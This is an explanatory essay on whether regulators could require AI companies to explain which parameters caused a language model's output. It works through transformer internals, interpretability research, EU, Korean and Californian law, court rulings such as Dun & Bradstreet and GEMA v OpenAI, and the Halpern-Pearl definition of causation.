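# Whether regulators can require explanations of which parameters caused a language model's output

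## What a parameter-level explanation would contain

A parameter-level explanation of a language model's output identifies which numbers inside the model caused that output and describes what they did. A language model is a program that continues a text one fragment at a time, and its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that an automated training process sets. A legislature or regulator that wants to hold AI companies accountable for their models' output could in principle demand such explanations. Whether companies could comply, and whether anyone could check that they had, depends first on what the demand means.

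Suppose a bank gives a loan applicant's file to a language model, the model recommends declining the loan, and the loan officer follows the recommendation. The applicant complains, and the regulator asks the company that developed the model which parameters caused the recommendation. The question is ambiguous. The company could answer one version of it within the day, but another version is a research problem that nobody has solved for a model of commercial size.

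### How a transformer produces a token

The large commercial models are transformers, a type of neural network. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one variant, the decoder-only transformer, as the standard architecture behind OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude.

The software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers, several thousand of them in a large model. This list is the start of the residual stream, a running total that the model keeps for each token position. The stream then passes through a stack of layers, often dozens, and each layer adds two things to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update at layer $\ell$ as

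$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}}$$

where $h$ is the residual stream, the first $\Delta$ comes from the layer's attention heads and the second from its feed-forward block.

Attention heads move information between positions. For the current token, a head computes a weight for each position up to that point, multiplies the streams at those positions by a matrix of parameters, and adds up the results in proportion to the weights. In the loan file, a head might carry something about the figure after "monthly income" to the position where the verdict will appear. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based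 Language Models*, call the numbers in the middle neuron activations. They also report a common interpretation of the block, in which each column of the first matrix detects a pattern and the matching row of the second matrix supplies what the block adds to the stream when that pattern is present.

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Separate software then picks a token, often at random, weighted by those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token.

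The random draw complicates the regulator's question. Suppose the model assigns "decline" a probability of 0.6 and "approve" 0.4 at the decisive position. The same file, with the same parameters and activations, will then end in a refusal six times out of ten. The parameters account for the 60:40 split but not for the result of the draw. If the operator has set the software to always pick the most likely token, the refusal is certain and this problem does not arise. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) accordingly assigns sampling to the "language model system", the wider software that contains the model and any tools, automatic prompts or other models it uses.

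Parameters also differ from activations. Parameters are the entries of the model's matrices, and they stay the same for every applicant. Activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular prompt, such as attention weights, neuron activations and the successive states of the residual stream. If the model recommends refusing one applicant and accepting another, the parameters alone cannot explain why, because they are identical in both cases. The difference must come from the applicants' files, and so from the activations, or from the random sampling of the output. The parameters do explain why this model treats files of that kind as it does, when a different model, or the same one before its last round of training, might treat them differently.

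### Inputs, activations, training data and parameters

"What caused the refusal?" can be a question about the applicant's file, and this version is the easiest to test. An analyst deletes a token from the file, runs the model again and measures how much the probability of a refusal changes. If deleting "self-employed" lowers the probability of "decline" from 0.6 to 0.35, the word gets a score of 0.25. Anyone who can submit prompts and see the output probabilities can do this without access to the model's internals. Other methods need less computation and use the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each input. Ferrando and colleagues warn that where the output has levelled off, the gradient can be close to zero even for an input that matters a great deal. Some methods correct for this by averaging gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real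 one.

An analyst with access to a model's internals can ask which activations carried the effect. Each component adds its output to the residual stream. As Ferrando and colleagues show, one can therefore write the logit of "decline" as a sum with one term for each attention head, one for each feed-forward block and one for the original token. A model with 80 layers and 64 heads per layer would have 5,201 such terms. Each term measures only a direct contribution, though, and a head in layer 10 also changes the input to the 70 layers above it. Their primer also works through a toy transformer with two layers and one head in each, simplified so that every step is linear. It has four routes from input to output: one that bypasses both heads, one through each head alone, and one through both in turn. Each further layer doubles the number, so 80 of these simplified layers would have about $10^{24}$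 routes. Researchers mostly deal with this by altering activations and measuring how the output changes, which a later section covers.

The cause might also lie in the training data. Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if its developers retrained it without one training example. For language models, these estimates rely on heavy approximation because retraining for each example would be too expensive. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of influence functions on small models with controlled training data. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86 percent of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the relevant construction, but for facts, at most 35 percent mentioned both of the things that the fact connects, such as Paris and France.

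The regulator literally asked about parameters, and researchers have had less success with that question than with the one about activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that earlier research uncovered substantial structure in what models represent internally but made little progress on how the parameters do the computing. A complete list of the parameters involved, though, is very easy to produce.

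### The complete record of one answer

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) counts about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) uses the same rule for recent reasoning models. In a dense model, every token passes through all the weight matrices, so a dense model with 70 billion parameters performs about 140 billion operations per token. A 1,000-token answer takes about $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ operations, and reading a 3,000-token loan file beforehand adds another $4.2 \times 10^{14}$.

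Attention also involves some arithmetic that doesn't use parameters. The formula from Kaplan and colleagues gives about 5 billion such operations per token, assuming 80 layers, a residual stream 8,192 numbers wide and 4,000 tokens of context. This adds less than 4 percent to the arithmetic that uses parameters.

The company could record all of this. If each layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers, there are about 2.6 million neuron activations per token and 2.6 billion for the answer, which take up about 5 gigabytes at two bytes each. The company could instead keep only the weights, the prompt and the sampled tokens, and recompute the rest when the regulator asks, with small rounding differences between machines. Either method would produce a computational trace, which is the complete record of the numbers computed on the way to the output, without interpretation.

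A parameter-level explanation would list nearly every parameter in the model. The main exceptions are those for vocabulary items that appear in neither the file nor the answer. To explain a refusal, the company would therefore have to list almost all 70 billion parameters, and it would have to send practically the same list to an applicant whom the model recommended accepting. Mixture-of-experts models route each token through only some of their parameters, which shortens the list, but for a large model it still has billions of entries.

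Nobody who read such a record would learn why the model decided against the applicant. It doesn't show which operations could have come out differently without changing the verdict, and it is vastly longer than the answer it is supposed to explain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard it as the odd feature of the whole field that researchers know the weights and architecture exactly, can compute the output for any input and can intervene at any point, yet still do not understand the system. In their view, understanding requires compression into a description that is shorter than the data, exploits its regularities and lets a person anticipate new cases.

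A rule requiring companies to "disclose the cause" would be trivial to satisfy if the cause is everything that went into the output, though companies might well object on commercial grounds to handing over their weights. If the cause is the part of the model that made the difference, together with what that part did, companies would have to identify that part and explain what it did.

The work of Bushnaq and colleagues shows how far researchers have got with the harder version. They start from the observation that a parameter can take part in the arithmetic without affecting the result. A weight that multiplies an activation of zero contributes nothing, and networks appear to leave many of their parameters idle in this way on any given input. Their method splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces, called subcomponents, and trains a second network to predict which pieces the output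 depends on at each token. They applied it to a model with four layers and 67 million parameters, roughly a thousandth of the size of the one in the loan example. An average of 205 of the about 10,000 subcomponents in use, or 2.1 percent, mattered at any one token.

That is a large reduction, and many of the pieces respond to recognisable kinds of text. But a subcomponent in one of this model's feed-forward matrices is a pattern spread over all 2.4 million entries, so naming it identifies a way the whole matrix acts, not a short list of parameters. The 205 pieces also leave out a good deal. When the researchers ran the model with only the pieces rated as mattering at all, its predictions were as poor as those of the original model after about 12 percent of its training. They then searched for harmful ways of removing only pieces rated unimportant. After 20 steps of that search, the model's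 predictions had shifted moderately, and after 320 steps they bore little relation to the original ones. The researchers say their explanations are incomplete because they trace which pieces influenced which others without giving the function that connects them.

### Scores, mechanisms and reasons

A company might call several kinds of answer an explanation, even though they fall between the bare trace and something the applicant could use. An attribution score, such as the 0.25 for "self-employed", estimates how much something mattered but not how it affected the output. Scores for attention heads or subcomponents have the same limit, and Bushnaq and colleagues note that scores based on gradients can even misjudge how much something mattered.

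A mechanism would explain how the model produced its output. In the loan example, certain attention heads might carry the income figure to the last position, where a group of neurons compares it with the monthly repayment, and later layers raise the logit of "decline" if the repayment is too large a share of income. This example is invented, and a real mechanism could be much messier.

The applicant, by contrast, probably wants a reason she can contest, such as "The bank took your income to be 1,900 euros a month, and at 2,400 it would have approved the loan." She could then produce a payslip, or argue that the bank should have counted her freelance work. The second half of that reason is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what change in the input would have changed the output. An analyst can often find one by running the model on altered files, without examining its internals.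 A description of the mechanism may help confirm the reason, for instance by showing that the model had used her rent in place of her income, but it may also be true and detailed yet useless to her. The EU's highest court has already refused to accept a bare algorithm as an explanation to the person affected (see the next section).

Mechanistic interpretability, the field that looks for such mechanisms, has a fairly strict definition of an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require it to be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation accounts for the probabilities the neural network outputs, not for the sampling or other software around it. An ontic explanation refers to things that really exist in the network rather than to convenient idealisations. A causal-mechanistic explanation goes from cause to effect step by step without gaps, so a finding that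 applicants from certain postcodes get more refusals would not count, however strong the correlation. A falsifiable explanation is one that an experiment could show to be wrong.

An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's own, layer by layer. In lending, a rule based on the applicant's debt-to-income ratio might predict all of a model's recommendations on a bank's test files even though the model relied on the length of the applicant's employment history, because the two happened to be correlated in those files. Comparing outputs on those files would not reveal the error, but comparing intermediate steps would.

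The regulator's letter does not fit this definition neatly. The regulator asks about a decision of the bank's system, but a model-level explanation covers only one part of that system. If the bank's software searched a database first, or called the model several times and combined the answers, the decisive step may have happened outside the model. The regulator also asks for parameters, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network's behaviour is generally explained by features rather than by parameters or neurons. Features are patterns in the activations that stand for some property of the input, and researchers have to posit them and then test for them, much as physicists did with subatomic particles. Bushnaq and colleagues offer more support for the regulator's focus on parameters. They object that accounts built on activations typically replace parts of the network with simpler substitute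 functions, which makes it hard to relate the account to the parameters that do the computing. Researchers have not settled this disagreement, and a regulator that required an answer in terms of parameters would be taking a side in it.

There is also no natural level of detail at which an explanation is complete. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation depends on what the person asking already understands and wants to do with it. Someone who needs a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs far more precision than someone who wants to monitor a model or steer it roughly. A rule would therefore have to state its purpose before anyone could judge whether an explanation was good enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also concede that the effort to explain networks rests on a conjecture that humans can understand most of what matters in a network's behaviour, and they don't argue that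 it is true.

Inconsistent vocabulary makes drafting harder still. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) report in *Explainability of Large Language Models* that researchers sometimes use "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms and sometimes distinguish them. When they distinguish them, interpretability traditionally means that a person can follow a model's inner workings without further processing, as with a small decision tree, and explainability means that a secondary method produces an account of the output afterwards. A legal text that used either word without defining it would let companies choose which meaning to apply. Under the traditional definitions, a duty to use "interpretable" models would rule out every large language model, while a bank could meet a duty of "explainability" by listing the most influential words in the file. Neither duty would require anyone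 to name a parameter.

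## What existing law requires and what regulators can compel

The EU, South Korea and California all have laws in force that require companies to disclose something about their AI systems, but none requires them to say which parameters caused a particular output. EU law comes closest. Someone affected by an automated decision can demand an explanation, but it need not cover the model's internals. Officials can demand access to the internals of some systems, though the company may not have to explain them.

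### The refused phone contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them by automated means alone. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled most of what this phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 27 February 2025).

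A mobile operator refused to sign or extend a contract for 10 euros a month with a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her finances too weak (paragraph 16 of the judgment). CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her any more, and lost in October 2019. The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which the court found too little for her to understand her score. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the agency had done enough, although it had disclosed nothing further, and CK sued again.

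The Administrative Court in Vienna had to determine what the agency must disclose to CK, and it appointed an expert. Paragraph 24 lists what the expert thought she should receive: the personal data the agency had used, the mathematical formula behind the score, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the answer. The court had reason to distrust the agency, because the information it sent CK showed very good credit standing, yet her actual profile had led to her being refused a 10-euro contract. Among other things, the court asked the Court of Justice whether CK was entitled to the "parameters and input variables" behind her rating and to an explanation of how they influenced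 it.

These would be reasonable things to ask for with a simple scorecard. If the agency gave 12 points for age and 8 for address, CK could redo the sum herself. For a language model, the formula is the whole network, so the same request amounts to asking for the computational trace.

The Court of Justice reasoned from the purpose of the right instead of adopting the expert's list. It said the purpose is to let people state their view of a decision and contest it, which they cannot do without understanding the reasons (paragraphs 55 and 56). The explanation therefore has to be concise and intelligible. The Court concluded that neither a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step is good enough (paragraph 59). A bank that sent a rejected applicant 70 billion weights, or 5 gigabytes of activations, would not meet this requirement.

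Under paragraph 58, the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" in using the person's data to reach the result. Paragraph 61 adds that the person must be able to understand which of her data went into the decision, and that complexity does not excuse the company from explaining. For profiling like CK's, paragraph 62 allows the national court to accept a statement of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A bank could also supply this kind of counterfactual explanation for a language model.

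The words "actually applied" may require more than that. They amount to a requirement of faithfulness, which mattered in CK's case. Paragraph 65 obliges the agency to explain how it arrived at her real profile, rather than the flattering result it had sent her. But a model might use income mainly as a clue to whether someone is self-employed. The statement that 2,400 euros a month would have secured the loan can then still be true, and the applicant can still act on it, even though it does not describe how the model used her income. The Court did not have to decide whether such a statement would describe the procedure actually applied, because the case concerned a score that the expert expected to reduce to a formula. A claimant could argue that the statement does not describe that procedure, but paragraph 62 makes this argument difficult, at least where the counterfactual is accurate.

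The GDPR right also covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, and in the loan example an officer signs off on the model's recommendation. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the Court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, so the right probably still applies when the officer routinely follows the model. The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. That would normally be the bank or a credit agency, and a bank that rents a model over the internet does not have its weights.

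### Duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists most of the uses that count, including assessing whether individuals are creditworthy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It left Articles 86, 91 and 92 and Annex IV unchanged.

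| Provision | Who owes it to whom | What they owe | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Provider to deployer | A system whose output the deployer can interpret, with instructions for use | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Annex IV, points 2(b) and 2(e) | Provider to authorities, on request | A technical file covering the design and the measures for human oversight | Same dates as Article 13 |
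| Article 86 | Deployer to affected person | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, but see below |
| Article 75a(6) | Provider, or a deployer in the same group, to the EU's AI Office | Access to certain systems and explanations relating to them | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 91 and 92 | Provider of a general-purpose model to the Commission | Documents, information and access for evaluation | 2 August 2026 |

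Article 13 of the AI Act, as it appears in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A strict reading could bar large language models from high-risk uses altogether, but the rest of the article points to a milder one. It calls for an "appropriate type and degree" of transparency, and most of it concerns the instructions for use, which must cover matters such as accuracy, known risks and suitable input data. "Where applicable", the instructions must also describe the system's technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output. On the milder reading, a provider whose system has no such capabilities would have nothing to describe. Article 14, on human oversight, has a similar qualification,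 since it requires the people overseeing a system to be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available.

The wording that looks most like a parameter-level duty is in point 2(b) of Annex IV, which requires the technical file to set out the system's general logic, what the provider designed it to optimise for, and "the relevance of the different parameters". The Act does not define parameters. A lawyer could argue that the phrase includes the weights, because the Act elsewhere distinguishes the "learnable" parameters that training fits from the non-learnable ones that developers tune. But point 2(b) concerns design specifications and the choices behind them. In a credit scorecard, the parameters would be things like income and length of employment, and a provider can say how relevant each is. Nobody can do that for each of 70 billion weights,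 and the provider only has to supply the listed information "as applicable". Even on the widest reading, the provider would describe the system in general before putting it on the market, and would not have to explain why the system recommended refusing a particular applicant.

Point 2(e) requires the file to contain an assessment of the human oversight measures, including the technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs. This assessment could cover an interpretability tool if the provider ships one, but the provider chooses which measures to build.

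No outside body examines the file on a credit-assessment system before the system goes on sale. The provider checks its own compliance under Annex VI and keeps the documents available to national authorities for ten years. Independent assessors, called notified bodies, examine certain biometric systems and AI in some regulated products. They have the Act's most explicit right to see weights. Under point 4.5 of Annex VII, they can get access to the trained model, including its relevant parameters, but only on a reasoned request and after all other reasonable means of verification have failed.

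Article 20 requires a provider to investigate the causes immediately when it learns that its high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must then inform the authorities, in particular about the nature of the non-compliance and the corrective action. The article sets no standard for how deep the investigation has to go, so it could stop at a faulty data feed or a badly worded prompt.

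Of these provisions, only Article 86 gives the loan applicant herself a right. She can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer that bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system (critical infrastructure excepted), if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one clearly applies where a human makes the final decision. But the main elements of a lending decision are things like income, debts and the bank's criteria, so the bank could meet the duty by telling her that the model had recommended refusal, that the officer had followed the recommendation, and that her repayments were too high for her income.

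It is not entirely clear when Article 86 starts to apply. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the consolidated text, under which the Act applies in general from 2 August 2026, with no exception for Article 86. However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. A bank could therefore argue that it has no high-risk system to explain before then. Article 111 could exempt some deployers for longer. It applies the Act to operators of high-risk systems already on the market on 2 December 2027 only if the design changes significantly afterwards, and the Act's definition of an operator includes deployers. On a literal reading, a bank that buys a credit tool in 2027 and leaves its design unchanged might never owe anyone an Article 86 explanation. Public authorities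 have a separate deadline of August 2030. Courts may read Article 111 more narrowly, and the GDPR right is available meanwhile.

### Powers to inspect

The regulator in the loan example has more legal power, depending on which regulator it is. Under Article 75a of the AI Act, which the Digital Omnibus added, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, may order companies "to provide access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems". No other provision of the Act comes as close to what the regulator asked for in its letter.

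The AI Office has this power over systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both, and over systems that form part of the very largest online platforms and search engines. If an AI company sells banks a ready-made credit tool that runs on its own model, the AI Office supervises the tool. If a bank builds the tool itself on a model it rents, the national authority supervises it, which in this case is usually the financial supervisor.

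The AI Office's power to issue such orders is worded broadly enough to cover a parameter-level explanation, but the Office may use it only to supervise compliance with the Act, and the Act imposes no duty to explain an output in terms of parameters. The Office would have to show that it needed the explanation to check compliance with a duty the Act does impose, such as meeting the accuracy requirements. Article 78 also limits authorities to data strictly necessary for assessing the risk and exercising their powers. The Office would have a stronger case for requesting analyses that already exist. If the company's researchers had traced a disputed recommendation through the model, the Office could order the company to hand over the results.

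Under Article 75c, a company that ignores such an order faces the Act's middle tier of fines, which Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* gives as up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request carries a fine of up to 7.5 million euros or 1 percent of turnover. But to impose this lower fine for a false account of a model's internals, the AI Office would have to show that the account was false, which requires an independent way to test it. The Act provides no such test, though the Office may appoint outside experts and auditors.

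Article 75a also lets the Office order a company to retain data, which may matter more in practice because the company can recompute the trace of a recommendation only from data it has kept. Providers must keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent they control them, but the Act does not require the logs to be detailed enough to repeat the computation.

Articles 91 and 92 apply to general-purpose models themselves, regardless of who builds systems on them. Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation that the Act requires providers of these models to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can then request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Source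 code describes the model's layers and order of operations, but the trained weights are typically stored in separate files. "Other technical means" could plausibly include running the model with its activations exposed.

None of this access provides an explanation by itself, because an inspector would understand the weights no better than researchers do. Officials could still answer narrower questions, such as whether the model on the company's servers is the one it documented, or how often the loan file ends in a refusal when they rerun it a thousand times.

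The Commission has also published a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and which providers of general-purpose models can use to show that they meet their duties. Released in July 2025, the code has a safety and security chapter that lets signatories choose among measures for reducing risk. One example it lists is transparency into a model's chain-of-thought reasoning, the text that some models write out before they answer. That text is itself output, so reading it is different from tracing parameters, and signatories don't promise to explain individual outputs. In its 2026 amendments, the European Union says that such codes have limited legal effect and don't create even a presumption that a company following them complies with the Act.

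### South Korea and the United States

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers "high-impact" AI, which includes loan screening, and requires operators to prepare and carry out a plan for explaining the system's final results, the main criteria behind them and, in outline, the training data. This duty resembles the EU duties in substance, since an operator can state a criterion such as the ratio of debt to income without identifying any weights. It applies only as far as is technically feasible. If a legislature attached the same condition to a parameter-level duty, companies could comply by showing that such explanations were not yet feasible, and their duty would grow as the science improved. The regulator would then need its own assessment of what is feasible, because the companies that run the largest models are best placed to know.

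The main American law on the most capable models is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, issue a report when they release a new model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Developers must describe their procedures and test results, but they need not explain any single answer. A second Californian law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. This summary is relevant if the "cause" of an output includes the training data, but it describes only whole datasets.

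In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill under which the Department of Energy could require developers of advanced AI systems to submit materials including source code, training data and model weights. This broad power to inspect would still not require developers to explain what the weights do. Americans rely mainly on older financial law for explanations of individual decisions, such as the notices that lenders send to applicants they reject.

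### Trade secrets and compelled speech

A company's first objection to any of these demands is likely to be that its model is a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed that objection in its judgment on CK's phone contract. Austrian law generally excluded access where it would compromise a business secret. The court held that EU law does not allow this, because the competing interests must be weighed case by case and a member state cannot decide the result in advance (paragraph 75). A company that considers the information protected must disclose it to the competent authority or court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see (paragraph 74).

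This procedure would suit a parameter-level explanation quite well. The applicant could receive a short statement of reasons, while a court and its expert examined any technical material the company had to support it. However, the procedure covers only information that the company would otherwise owe the applicant, and paragraph 59 suggests that this does not include raw internals.

The AI Act similarly protects secrets by requiring authorities to keep what they obtain confidential, secure it against intrusion and delete it once they no longer need it. These requirements matter greatly in practice for a leading model's weights, because anyone who copied the file could run the model. An authority can reduce the risk by inspecting the model on the company's premises or through a remote connection, without taking a copy.

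American companies can also use the First Amendment as a defence, because it limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. Disclosure rules survive most easily under the Supreme Court's decision in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), which allows states to require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell, provided the requirement is justified and not unduly burdensome. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court declined to apply this lenient standard to a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and extremism. The court held that the reporting requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it compelled the companies to express views on contested subjects.

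In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued California over AB 2013, claiming that the training-data summary the law requires is compelled speech and takes the company's trade secrets without compensation.

If a duty to explain outputs required a company to reveal weights and activations, the speech objection would be weak because these are facts, but the secrecy objection would be strong because they are what a company least wants to disclose. An interpretation of those numbers would reveal less, but researchers disagree about how to produce one, so a company could object that the state was forcing it to endorse a contested theory of its own product. That objection would probably have less force if the company reported to a regulator in confidence, much as banks routinely answer their supervisors' questions, and if the rule required it to describe the tests it had run and their results.

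### Song lyrics in the parameters

In one recent case, a court used a model's outputs to decide what its parameters contain. GEMA, the German collecting society for music rights, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. According to Chambers' *The historic ruling of the Regional Court in Munich*, GEMA claimed that the parameters of GPT-4 and GPT-4o stored the lyrics, including those of Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". OpenAI answered that its models reflect statistical patterns and do not store specific texts.

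The Munich Regional Court ruled on GEMA's claim against OpenAI on 11 November 2025. Peterka Partners, a law firm that summarised the court's press release, reports that the model produced nearly identical lyrics in response to simple prompts, and that the judges took this as evidence that it had memorised them in its parameters. According to the law firm CMS, it did not matter to the judges that the lyrics existed there only as probability values spread over many parameters. Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (2025) explains that the court treated both the lyrics memorised in the model and those delivered to the user as reproductions under copyright law. The court granted most of what GEMA asked for, including an injunction and damages, but Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) notes that it dismissed a claim over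 wrongly attributed, altered lyrics.

In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on an intellectual property blog, Wyczik objects that the ruling stretches the legal meaning of "reproduction" far beyond its intended scope. Härting's *GEMA wins against OpenAI*, a law firm's commentary, noted that the judgment was not yet final and that OpenAI had announced an appeal.

The factual inference is sound however the copyright question is resolved. A model is very unlikely to produce the full text of a particular song from a general knowledge of German, so unless the surrounding software fetched the lyrics from the internet, they must have come from what the model learned in training. GEMA did not need to show which parameters held them. The regulator in the loan example cannot draw a similar inference from the single word "decline", because the model could have based it on the applicant's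 income, her postcode or a misread date.

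## Theory: whether an output has one internal cause

The but-for test is lawyers' standard way of choosing between rival causes, such as an applicant's income, her postcode and a misread date. Under the test, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. An analyst can apply it inside a model by disabling a component and checking whether the output changes. This works only when each component does a separate job, because if two do the same job, disabling one may not change the output.

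### Two neurons that each suffice

Suppose a small lending model ends in two neurons, $a$ and $b$. Neuron $a$ outputs 1 when an applicant's repayments are high for her income, and neuron $b$ outputs 1 when she lives in certain postcodes. The model recommends refusal if $a + b \geq 1$. For one applicant, both neurons output 1.

If the analyst sets either $a$ or $b$ to 0, the sum is still 1 and the model still refuses. If he sets both to 0, the model recommends approval. By the but-for test, neither neuron caused the refusal, although together they account for it completely. An auditor who disabled components one at a time would report that the postcode neuron made no difference, yet the model would refuse a neighbour with modest repayments because of her postcode alone.

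The problem grows with the number of neurons. If ten neurons all output 1 and the model refuses when their sum is at least five, an analyst can disable any five of them without changing the output. Any of 252 sets of five neurons would produce the refusal on its own, and removing any of 210 sets of six would reverse it, but no single neuron passes the but-for test. The ablation experiments in the next section show that real language models also have backups of this kind.

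### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Philosophers studied this problem long before language models existed. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock gets there first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later, so her throw fails the but-for test, even though most people would say that she broke the bottle.

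Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causation, meaning the causation of one particular event, that handles such cases. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, calls their successive versions by far the most influential accounts of causation. The analyst describes the situation as a set of variables linked by equations. In Halpern's 2015 version, $X = x$ is a cause of an outcome $\varphi$ if three conditions hold. Both must actually have happened. There must be another value $x'$, and a possibly empty set of other variables $W$, such that changing $X$ to $x'$ while holding $W$ at its actual values $w$ would have prevented the outcome:

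$$[X \leftarrow x',\; W \leftarrow w]\,\neg\varphi$$

Finally, $X$ may be a group of variables, but it must not include any that the group could do without.

In the bottle story, Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If the analyst holds that fact fixed and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. The analyst cannot make Billy's throw matter in the same way by holding any actual fact fixed. The same method can be used in a neural network where a backup component starts working only once the main one is disabled. The analyst can disable the main component while holding the backup at its activation from the original run.

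The two lending neurons are different because neither pre-empts the other. Halpern discusses a forest fire with the same structure, in which a lightning strike and a dropped match would each have been enough to start the fire. The two earlier versions of the definition count each as a cause, since they allow the analyst to imagine the other one absent. The 2015 version allows the analyst to hold things fixed only as they actually were, so the cause is the lightning and the match together, and each is part of it. Under this version, the cause of the loan refusal is the pair of neurons. In the ten-neuron model there would be 210 causes, each a group of six neurons.

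This answer is sensible, but it depends on which variables the analyst chooses. In a variation on the forest fire, Halpern adds a variable that is true only if someone dropped a match and there was no lightning. The fire now occurs if there was lightning or if the new variable is true. These are the same circumstances as before, but lightning is now the only cause of the fire, and the match isn't even part of a cause. Someone could describe the lending model in the same way, with a variable $m$ for "the postcode neuron fired alone", which was 0 for this applicant. Holding $m$ at 0 and setting $a$ to 0 removes the refusal, so high repayments become the only cause and the postcode is no longer part of the explanation.

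Halpern considers this a strength of the definition, because whoever adds the variable has shown that they care only about whether lightning was responsible. But a company describing its own model could use it as a loophole. Regulators could close the loophole by requiring the company to use components that exist in the network, which would exclude $m$. They would then have to take a side in the dispute between features and subcomponents.

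The analyst also has to decide which alternative values count, because the definition requires only that some other value would have prevented the outcome. The toy neurons have one alternative each, but a 16-bit activation has tens of thousands, and setting almost any activation or parameter in a large model to an extreme value would probably change the output. If every possible value counts, nearly everything in the model becomes a cause, and the regulator again has only the computational trace. Analysts often use zero as the only alternative, but *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) reports the criticism that zero is a somewhat arbitrary choice and can misrepresent what a neuron does in the working network.

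Under the older versions, what counts as a cause also depends on which outcomes were possible. In a 17–2 vote between two candidates, those versions count the 17 winning voters as causes of the victory, but not the two losing voters. If a third candidate stands and receives no votes, the two losing voters also become causes, because in some hypothetical case they could have helped the third candidate to a tie. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so components that pushed it towards "approve" could count as causes of "decline" because they might have pushed it towards "refer" instead. The 2015 version avoids this result.

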